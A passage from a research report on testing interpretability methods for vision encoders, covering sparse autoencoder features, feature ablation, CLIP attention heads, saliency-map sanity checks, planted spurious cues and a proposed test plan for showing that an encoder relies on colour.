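Features also move between layers during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained autoencoders on the class token at many layers and stages of training, and matched features that were activated by the same images. Features moved mostly early in training, and more often to earlier layers than to deeper ones. The deeper layers settled first. If colours and lines occupy the early layers here too, they may be among the last features to settle. This is a guess, because the method tracks features whether or not anyone can name them, and the class token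 may miss much of what the patches contain.

### Where a feature fires and what causes it

A vision transformer mixes information between patches, so a feature in the later layers may fire on one patch because of what is in another. For example, a feature that fires on a plain wall might be responding to a striped shirt elsewhere in the picture, and someone who looked only at the highlighted patches would mislabel the feature "plain wall".

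*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) introduces CaFE, a method that traces a feature's activation to the image patches that cause it. CaFE starts with the activation at one patch and works backwards through the autoencoder and the transformer, dividing the activation at each step among the inputs that contributed to it, until each patch of the original image has a score. In one CLIP example, a feature labelled "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but CaFE attributed this activation to spilled pills. The feature fired only when the image contained both the pills and a frowning face.

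The scores were checked with insertion tests, which start with a blank image, add patches of the photograph in order of importance, and record how quickly the feature's activation recovers. For example, if the full photograph gives an activation of 10, and the first five patches on one list bring it to 8 while the first five on another bring it to 3, the first list better identifies the patches that cause the activation. The area under the recovery curve summarises the result.

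Patches chosen by tracing restored the activation better than the patches where the feature was most active, at every layer tested. The paper's backward method, AttnLRP, also did better than three other ways of assigning scores. The paper plots these results without printing the values. Tracing gave a modest improvement even for features that fired at the location of their cause. However, a few patches on a blank background are an unfamiliar input, as they were for RELAX, and a feature might respond differently to the same patches in a complete photograph.

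Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand, looking for ones that fired in a different part of the image from their cause. These were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22 of 24, where they made up about 14%. Naming such a feature from its highlighted patches could give it the wrong name. The researchers acknowledge that the count depends on their judgement.

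It can also be unclear how much of the image a feature uses. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a feature named "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of its fur. They take two crops of an image, one shifted by one patch in each direction, so that most patches contain the same pixels in both crops but have slightly different surroundings and positions. A feature's activation should stay on the same pixels if it depends on what is inside a patch, but may move if it depends on the wider image.

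The score is the average distance that the activation has to move, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid. On a 13 × 13 grid of patches, if an activation concentrated on one patch moves three patches to the right, the score is 3/(13√2) ≈ 0.16. A fur feature and an eye detector should both score near 0, so a low score narrows down the possible names but doesn't distinguish texture from local shape.

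Texture and colour features can be even harder to separate, because they often fire on the same patches. A bird's speckled brown breast might activate one feature for speckles and another for brown, and their top images would look nearly the same. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore strengthen or weaken one feature and use a decoder to turn the edited vectors back into an image. If z is the feature's activation on a patch and d its direction, they change the patch vector from h to

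h′ = h + (γ − 1) z d

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. If weakening the feature fades the speckles but leaves the brown, "speckles" is a better name for it than "brown".

The test covered 1,000 features. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra received some evidence about what the feature responds to, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the results for DINOv3 on a collection of bird photographs and on ImageNet.

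| Evidence shown | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| High-activation and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| High, low and edited images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding images with low activation helped more than adding edited ones. This makes sense because a brown bird without speckles that doesn't activate a feature is good evidence that the feature isn't "brown". When the model already had photographs with high and low activation, adding edited images raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points in all six tests on birds and cars, across two encoders. On ImageNet, edited images made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

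The edited images also depend on the decoder. If brown and speckles usually appear together in its training images, the decoder might alter both when only one has changed. The evaluator was a model, and people might benefit more or less than it did from seeing the edits.

### Removing a feature

Researchers can remove, or ablate, a feature by subtracting its contribution from the vector and running the later layers on what remains. In the invented example, subtracting 2.5 × (1, 0) from (3, 0.2) leaves (0.5, 0.2). The 0.2 is the trace of red, and the 0.5 is the part of the stripes that remains because the autoencoder estimated them at 2.5 instead of 3.

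The other way is to set the feature's activation to 0 and pass on the reconstruction. In this example the reconstruction is then (0, 0), so the red disappears along with the stripes. If the network's output changes, the loss of red could be the reason.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the second way on a ConvNeXt network and includes two controls. One passes on the reconstruction with nothing removed, (2.5, 0) in the example, to measure the damage done by the autoencoder alone. The other removes a random feature. The experiment removes each feature either at the one position where it is most active or at all 49 positions in the last layer's grid. It then measures changes in the correct class's score and probability, the margin between classes, and the predicted label.

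A random feature is a fair control only if removing it changes the vector about as much as removing the chosen feature does. If the chosen feature is active at 40 positions and the random one at two, removing the chosen feature will probably have the larger effect, whatever it represents.

Researchers also have to choose a value to replace the feature's activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on most images and 5 on striped ones. Setting it to 0 gives every image an unusual activation, and accuracy might fall even on plain objects. Replacing it with its average or median removes the difference in that feature between striped and plain images and keeps the vectors closer to those the later layers received during training.

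*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an autoencoder may learn a feature's direction perfectly but fail to activate the learned feature when the true one is present. Removing the learned feature would then change nothing, and comparing directions would not reveal the problem.

### Colour, texture and shape heads in CLIP

Researchers can also remove parts of the encoder directly, without an autoencoder. In a transformer, each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head weights the patches differently, adds up information from them and passes on the result. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked out what individual heads in CLIP contribute.

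Their method relies on the fact that each layer adds its output to a running total. Apart from a normalisation step, CLIP's final image vector is therefore a sum:

image vector = P z₀ + Σ P aₗ + Σ P mₗ

Here z₀ is the initial class token, aₗ and mₗ are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer l add to it, and P is the matrix that maps the result into CLIP's shared image-text space. Each aₗ is a sum over heads, so every head has its own term.

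Replacing all the mₗ terms with their averages over ImageNet reduced the accuracy of one large CLIP model only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Averaging every attention layer except the last four in the same way also had little effect, so Gandelsman and colleagues focused on the 64 heads in those four layers. This experiment removes only what a layer adds directly to the final vector and keeps what it passes to later layers, so an early layer that detects edges could be essential and still show almost no direct effect.

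To name a head, the TextSpan algorithm starts with a large pool of image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose CLIP vector accounts for the most variation in the head's output across many images, subtracts that variation, and repeats the search on the remainder. The table shows some of the first five descriptions for three heads.

| Head | Descriptions | Name |
|---|---|---|
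| Layer 22, head 11 | Red, charcoal grey, sepia | Colours |
| Layer 23, head 12 | Woven basket, houndstooth, quilted fabric | Textures |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval | Shapes |

The heads' names are plausible, but the algorithm can choose only from the pool of descriptions it is given. A head may also do more than its first few descriptions cover. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extended the method to six CLIP models and scored how entangled the heads' properties were. The two larger models scored 0.34 and 0.36, and the four smaller ones scored between 0.44 and 0.54, so the heads separated properties better in the larger models.

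Gandelsman and colleagues used CLIP's colour and texture heads to search for images with similar colours or textures. The searches show that the heads carry this information, but not whether CLIP relies on them to classify objects.

One experiment tested whether the model uses a different kind of cue, the background. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Most birds appear against the matching background, so a model can learn to classify the bird by its background. Removing the attention heads associated with this misleading cue raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 48% to 73%.

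General damage would normally lower accuracy, so an improvement like this is good evidence that the intact model used what those heads provide. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison in which the same number of other late heads are removed, since any large removal could shift the balance between the two answers. The cue is a whole background, so the result doesn't show which of its colours, textures and layout the model used.

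### Removing one misleading feature

Removing a sparse feature is a smaller change than removing a whole head. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined seven ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on something that often appears with the object, such as graffiti in photographs of freight cars or a feeder in those of hummingbirds. For each class, the researchers traced the decision on a single image, identified the misleading feature and removed it.

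The classifier then gave a higher score to a picture of the real object than to a picture containing only the misleading cue in 90.4% of comparisons, up from 85.4%. Overall accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, falling from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images for each class, reached 91.7% on the same comparison, so using one feature found in one image was almost as effective.

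Overall accuracy changed little, so the removal did little general damage. SpuFix shows how much improvement is possible, but removing a random feature from the same layer would be a better test of whether this particular feature was responsible.

The study did use random controls when it tested its traced circuits, which are sets of linked features. It kept the features in a circuit and measured how much of the score for the correct class remained. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, 94% remained for the label-trained transformer, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP, compared with between 27% and 30% for random circuits. The tracing therefore finds features that matter to the model's answer, whether or not the names given to them are accurate.

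None of the seven cues was purely a colour, a texture or a shape. Graffiti comes closest to a texture, but it is also colourful and full of letters. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses graffiti to recognise freight cars, but weak evidence about its use of texture in general.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different features, because training starts from random numbers set by a "seed". If a "texture" feature appears in one autoencoder but not in another, the effect of removing it may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

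Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matching features has the same effect. For each feature in one autoencoder, Li found the feature in another whose direction was the best match, removed each of them separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output:

ε = Σ ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ ‖first change‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half its size, ε is exactly 0.25. If the two changes are the same size, they can differ in direction by at most about 29°.

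| Encoder and layer | Features per autoencoder | Matched pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

Each percentage is based on 2,560 pairs. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, or when the second autoencoder had random directions that were fixed during training. The matched features therefore agree far more than expected by chance, so they reflect something in the encoder.

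The low figure for layer 6 is a serious problem for anyone who generalises from removing a single feature there. In a stricter test, a feature passed only if removing it had the same effect as removing its match in all four other autoencoders. Only 50 of 640 features passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 368 of 640 in the best case.

The differences between the three settings are hard to explain. The autoencoders at layer 6 had an average of 552 active features per vector, compared with 76 in the best case, and an edit at layer 6 also passes through more of the encoder before reaching the output. All the autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, so larger ones might agree more often.

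Two features whose directions had a high cosine similarity could still fail the test, because they can fire on different parts of the image. Comparing what the features add to the vectors at the edited layer predicted the outcome better. It made 23 to 34 errors in each set of 2,560 pairs, while a rule based on directions made 57 to 86. Researchers could therefore use a check that takes little compute to find features that are likely to pass across seeds before running a full ablation. Li tested only effects on the output, so two features could pass and still deserve different names. Names couldn't be tested because too few features matched the available object labels.

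### Components spread over several features

An autoencoder's loss does not reward keeping a separate feature for each perceptual component. Suppose the vector for a striped red scarf is (3, 4), and a dictionary contains three directions, (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for red, and (0.6, 0.8) for the combination. The scarf could be 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which has a total activation of 7, or 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which has a total of 5. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the penalty on total activation favours the combination. Removing the "stripes" feature then changes nothing for this scarf, and someone who sees this may conclude that the model doesn't use stripes.

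The dictionary might not contain the component, because there is no guarantee that it has a feature for the concept a researcher wants to remove (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

The obvious response is to remove several features together. Gu and colleagues do something similar when they edit features of the class token, which their decoder can't turn into an image directly. They find the patch features that most affect a class-token feature and combine their directions into one edit. These patch features often have different activation patterns and effects, but together they reliably change the class-token feature. An apparently single feature at the end of the network may therefore depend on several different ones a layer earlier.

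Li also tested whether splitting explains the disagreement between seeds. If one autoencoder's "stripes" feature were split into two in another, removing both should have the same effect as removing the one. But using a weighted combination of the second autoencoder's features raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best case, so most of the failures must have some other cause.

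Removing more features lowers the risk of missing part of a component but raises the risk of removing something else too. If the directions for stripes and fences overlap, removing the stripe direction also weakens the representation of fences. Measuring performance on several tasks helps to detect this. Ro and colleagues removed groups of CLIP features and trained probes to classify images, mark out objects and estimate depth. Features tied to a patch's contents mainly carried fine spatial detail, while features that depended on the wider image carried more information about the overall scene. An ablation tested only on classification could miss the loss of spatial detail.

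### A test of how interpretable the features are

The interpretation of an ablation result also depends on the feature's name, and names may be less reliable than published examples suggest. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested names by how well they predict a feature's activations. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and used a captioning model to describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. The language model Gemma was given the captions and activations for five images and generated an explanation of what the feature responds to. It then used that explanation to predict the activations for ten other images. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

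The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across all 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and image collection, yet the autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance in the vectors. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a representation accurately even when its features are not easy to describe. The usual measures of quality were mostly inconsistent with this score and with each other.

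The score measures something real, since shuffling the captions reduced it from 0.35 to −0.01. A study with 16 people found a correlation of 0.62 between their scores and Gemma's, but it covered only two features and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

The low scores may not hold for all vision autoencoders, because many of those tested were hardly sparse. About half the features were active at a time in the basic version and a fifth in the TopK version. The third version, with under 1% active, scored between 0.28 and 0.43, which is better than TopK but still modest.

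Second, the captions lose information, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. Each caption covers a square 56 pixels wide, whereas an encoder's patch is about 16 pixels wide. A feature that responds to a fine ripple in one patch could be clear to someone looking at the patch and still get a low score because no caption mentions the ripple. The volunteers who found features easier to interpret than ordinary units looked at the patches themselves.

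Even so, the result makes it risky to rely on a name such as "texture" without testing it. If the name is wrong, the observed effect on the output is the same, but it is evidence for a different claim.

### When removal shows that a model uses texture

If removing a feature changes a model's output more than removing a random feature of similar size, the model depends on that feature. To conclude that the model uses texture, researchers also need evidence that the feature represents texture. They could change an object's texture while keeping its shape and colour, check that the feature responds, and repeat this for several kinds of object.

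A more direct test combines ablation with the image transformations that Burgert and colleagues used. The following results are invented.

| Model | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy on smoothed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 70% |
| "Texture" features removed | 72% | 69% |
| Random features removed | 88% | 68% |

Smoothing lowers the intact model's score by 20 percentage points. It lowers the score by only 3 points once the "texture" features are removed, but still by 20 after the removal of random features. The "texture" features must therefore have carried most of the information that smoothing destroys.

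If removing the "texture" features had instead reduced accuracy on smoothed photographs to 52%, smoothing would still lower accuracy by 20 points. The features would matter, but they would provide information that smoothing leaves intact, such as outlines. A researcher who tested only the original photographs couldn't distinguish the two cases, because accuracy falls from 90% to 72% in both.

Real filters don't separate texture from shape this cleanly, so a real result would be less clear-cut than this one.

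If removing texture features changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may still get texture from other features. Researchers can remove larger groups of features and check whether a probe can still decode texture from what remains. If the probe fails and the model still performs as well as before on photographs with their texture intact, the model probably doesn't need texture for that task.

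## Testing the explanation methods where the answer is known

Yarici and colleagues compared four collections of ordinary photographs, and flowers had the highest colour score, as most people would expect. A program that ignored the encoder and counted brightly coloured pixels would probably also put flowers first, so the result supports the method only if the method would have given a different answer for an encoder that ignored colour. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary encoder, so researchers build test cases where they know it.

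In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a heat map's appearance is weak evidence of what an image classifier depends on. They compared heat maps for a classifier with the output of an edge detector, which has no training and no access to the classifier, and some looked strikingly similar. An edge detector traces a bird's outline whatever the classifier depends on, so a heat map that traces the outline may reflect only the edges in the image.

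### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for saliency maps. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The other shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a normal network. A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned.

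The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the class score, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a similar gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the photograph, still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had been made random. But the correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost immediately when their signs were included, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

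A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), reports that these results depend on the task. It uses images containing two objects, only one of which determines the label, so the area an explanation should highlight is known. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient in a test that covers parts of the image and records the effect on the classifier. They give two reasons for the disagreement. The usual measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

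(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method produced fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about 0 and the similarity would be very low. The method would pass with an excellent score, although its maps contained no information. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them in this test.

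The other reason is that randomising the last layers leaves some of what a good map should show unchanged. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever the later layers do. A correct map will give it a low score both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, skip connections also carry information past the randomised layer, so the class scores before and after remained correlated.

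*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study outside vision, explains the predictions of an earth-system model and compares the trained model's maps with those of five randomised copies. As a control, it also compares the randomised copies' maps with each other, since it would otherwise be hard to tell whether a given similarity was high or low. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other.

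Researchers still use the weight test, but for a narrower purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among others.

The test would be easier for the colour, shape and texture maps to pass, but the result would be harder to interpret. These maps use only the encoder's output vectors, so they can't be insensitive to the weights in the way guided backpropagation is. But a random encoder can still respond to colour. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50. So if a trained encoder and a random one had similar colour maps, both maps might be correct.

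### Planting a feature

A stricter test trains a model to depend on a cue the researcher has chosen. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. To check that the model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class trained with the cue, they counted the model as dependent on the cue. They used models with switch rates below 10% for every cue and class as normal controls.

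The correct map for a dependent model highlights only the cue. For images with a tag, the table gives the SSIM between this correct map and the maps the methods produced. An SSIM of 1 means the two maps are identical. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
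|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag than when it used it. A tag is a small, high-contrast object, and these methods seem to highlight such objects whether or not the model uses them. All four methods would seem to work if we looked only at models that use the tag, so a fair test with a planted feature must also include a model that ignores it.

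None of the four methods reliably revealed dependence on the blurred background. TCAV, which measures how a class score changes when the network's activations move towards a concept chosen by the user, also missed the blur, though it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. A colour cast or a change of texture usually covers a large area, as the blur does, so success with a small tag is weak evidence that a method would detect either.

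In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) deliberately linked colour and shape to the correct answer in their images. Their program, Two4Two, draws two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks. The position of the legs determines the kind, but some positions are ambiguous, and colour then helps predict the kind. The shape of the blocks, which ranges from cubes to spheres, is also correlated with the kind of animal, but only when the legs already make the kind clear.

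Because the program can redraw an image with one property changed, the researchers could measure how much their classifier used each property. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's score changes explained by a straight-line fit to the changes in that property.

| Property changed | Answers that switched | Typical change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
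| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Changing the background, which had no connection with the answer, moved the score almost as far as changing the shape of the blocks. Unlike the background, shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction. Cosine similarity measures only how far a vector moves, so a sensitivity test could rank these two properties as nearly equal. The table also shows why researchers should measure a planted cue's effect after training instead of assuming it from how they made the images.

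### Deleting and inserting regions

Most published tests of importance maps either replace the highest-ranked pixels and record how quickly the class score falls (deletion), or start from a blank or blurred image and add pixels, as in CaFE's insertion tests. Neither kind of test uses a planted feature as the known answer.

The results of both tests depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Suppose a model's output is x₁ + 3x₂ and the two pixels have values 6 and 1. Setting each pixel to zero in turn changes the output by 6 and 3, so pixel 1 matters more, but adding 0.5 to each in turn changes it by 0.5 and 1.5, so pixel 2 matters more. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result for linear models. Replacing pixels with zeros favours methods such as RISE that take account of a pixel's value, whereas adding noise favours plain gradients.

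They found the same problem in a ResNet-50. They scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking changed with the fill. The insertion ranking was steadier because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still very unlike ordinary photographs, which also makes the ranking less useful. Most of the fills led the network to predict some class confidently even when they covered the entire image, so the fills had not removed all the evidence.

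For an encoder, the cosine similarity between the original and altered vectors can replace the class score. But a deletion test that greys out the highest-scoring area of a colour map would be partly circular, because the method makes the map by greying out patches. Changing the hue instead would be a more independent check.

Picard and colleagues propose a new fill, an image designed to bring all the activations just before the classifier to zero. It removes information and produces less unusual images than other fills do. But in a ResNet-50 those activations are the representation, and cosine similarity to a zero vector is undefined, so researchers testing an encoder would need another distance for the final steps.

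### Asking people what the model depends on

People can also take part in tests with a known answer. Sixt and colleagues built Two4Two, then recruited 240 people and kept 192 after checking their responses. Each person saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier.

One group saw only a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score. Another saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image redrawn to raise or lower the score. The third saw "concepts" found automatically in the network's activations, presented as sample images with highlighted regions. Random guessing would be right half the time.

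| Property | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 81% | 85% | 32% |
| Animal colour | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background colour | 96% | 79% | 19% |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images. They helped people notice the colour cue, but they also led some to believe that the background mattered. Redrawing the images had changed the background slightly, about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, and several participants took these changes as evidence.

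The concepts did worse than guessing. They highlighted regions, which can't show whether the animal's colour or its shape is relevant, because both cover the same pixels. Separate maps for colour and shape are meant to solve this problem, so Two4Two would be a good place to test them. Any new map would have to help people more than the sorted images, which simply show which images the encoder places close together.

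In the study with planted tags, stripes and blur, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier depended on a planted cue and nobody had warned the participants, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three explanation methods. The explanations made people more cautious, but people did not clearly reject the model. When participants were warned, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with the other two methods.

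Neither study asked people to predict the model's next answer. Sixt and colleagues avoided this task because participants in earlier work had found it very hard. It would still be the most direct test of whether people understand an explanation, including one based on colour, shape and texture maps.

### How certain an importance map is

Masking methods use random masks, so running them twice gives slightly different maps. Wickstrøm and colleagues give each RELAX score an uncertainty:

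Uᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ (s(h, hₙ) − Rᵢⱼ)² Mᵢⱼ(n)

This measures how much the similarity varies among the masks that leave a pixel visible. Much of the variation comes from which other patches are hidden, so it doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of masks grows. It is not the margin of error on the pixel's score, which does shrink.

Setting the most uncertain pixels to zero raised the correlation between a pixel's importance and its effect on a separate classifier from 18.3 to 23.6 (out of 100) for the supervised encoder and from 20.2 to 22.9 for SimCLR. For SwAV, the correlation fell from 21.3 to 18.3, so this filter isn't a safe default.

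In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) argue that users need to know whether a pixel is important at all. If any score above 2 counts as important, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is as clearly important as one with 5.6 ± 0.1. REPEAT therefore makes ten RELAX maps with different masks. In each map, a pixel counts as important if its score is above the map's average. If p is the share of maps in which the pixel is important, its uncertainty is p(1 − p). A pixel that is important in every map has an uncertainty of 0, and one that is important in half of them has 0.25, the maximum.

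The formula weights each pass by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map. A pixel that passes in all ten maps with 80% of the highest score gets p = 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.16, although its result is the same in every map. A pixel that passes only once, with the same weight, gets p = 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.07. The weighting helps rank important pixels, but it makes the uncertainty harder to interpret.

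REPEAT did better than RELAX in most of the published tests:

- **Random weights.** Uncertainty maps should be more scattered for a random network than for a trained one, which would give a score above 0. On one collection of photographs, REPEAT scored 0.48 with a ResNet-50 and 0.13 with a vision transformer. RELAX scored −0.08 and −0.07.
- **Unfamiliar images.** Uncertainty should be higher for satellite images than for ordinary photographs. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, REPEAT scored 1.00 and 0.97. RELAX scored 0 with both encoders, which means it separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction.
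- **Poisoned images.** REPEAT's uncertainty picked out images with a faint pattern designed to disrupt training, scoring between 0.84 and 0.87 where guessing gives 0.5. Its importance scores managed at most 0.62.

It failed on small pictures of clothing, scoring about 0.001 with the transformer. The researchers suspect that the plain black backgrounds led it to rate most patches as unimportant with high confidence. The encoders in this test and the first two were trained with labels, so the results may not carry over to self-supervised encoders.

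This kind of uncertainty estimate can't detect an error that every run shares. Ten colour maps of an encoder that is insensitive to colour would agree almost perfectly, and their agreement score could still be high, as in the two-pixel example.

### A test plan for "this encoder relies on colour"

The following plan is original to this report. It applies to any method that gives an encoder a colour score, and it requires the researcher to set the pass marks in advance.

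| Step | Expected result | Conclusion if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control: an encoder trained only on grey images | Colour score of 0 | The score measures something other than colour |
| Positive control: an encoder trained with a planted colour cue | High score, rising with the cue's measured effect | The method can miss colour, so a low score means little |
| Remove colour in two ways | Both move the vectors clearly | The claim holds for only one kind of change |
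| Measure a later task without colour | Accuracy falls | The encoder is sensitive to colour, but the task doesn't use it |

Training the negative control on grey images isn't enough to make it colour-blind. Suppose a filter in the encoder's first layer multiplies red by 0.5, green by 0.3 and blue by −0.2. The three values are equal in a grey pixel, so only the sum of the weights, 0.6, affects the result. Training on grey images doesn't determine how that sum is divided among the channels, and this filter still responds differently to red and blue. The encoder should therefore convert every input to grey as its first step. Turning a photograph grey in the same way then doesn't change its vector, so any colour score above 0 is an error in the method.

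For the positive control, the researcher could render objects in every combination of shape, texture and colour, and train the encoder to match images that share only their colour. The theory of content and style predicts that the encoder will keep colour and discard shape and texture. Recolouring some test images will show whether it has kept colour. If the vectors hardly change, it hasn't, and the control can't be used to test the explanation method. Training several encoders, with colour matching in 25%, 50% or 100% of pairs, would also show whether the method's score reflects the size of the effect, which a rescaled agreement score can't do.

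The two ways of removing colour could be converting the photograph to grey and replacing its hues with random ones of the same lightness, which keeps the image colourful but removes its original colours. If only the grey version changes the vectors, the encoder may represent whether a photograph is in colour but not which colours it contains. This is a realistic possibility, since Chen and colleagues' probes distinguished colour from grey almost perfectly in SimCLR.

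The last step is to train a classifier, for example to name bird species, on the frozen vectors of colour photographs and test it on the vectors of grey ones. The negative control should lose no accuracy. If the encoder under test does, a second classifier trained on the vectors of grey photographs helps interpret the loss. If the second classifier does as well on grey photographs as the first did on colour ones, a classifier can use colour for the task but doesn't need it.

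Researchers have already carried out parts of this plan:

- For the negative control, the closest case in the studies above is the network that Bau and colleagues examined, which took grey photographs as input and had almost no colour detectors.
- Sixt and colleagues planted a colour cue and measured its effect, though in a classifier trained with labels.
- Burgert and colleagues altered colour in two ways, by turning images grey and by swapping their colour channels, and recorded the labels that networks gave.
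- Zhuang measured how much accuracy self-supervised encoders lost on grey images.

None of these studies ran all four steps on one encoder or used them to check a colour map. If an encoder passed all four, the researcher could say that it relies on colour for the task tested, and how much in percentage points. For a different task, the researcher would need to repeat only the last step.
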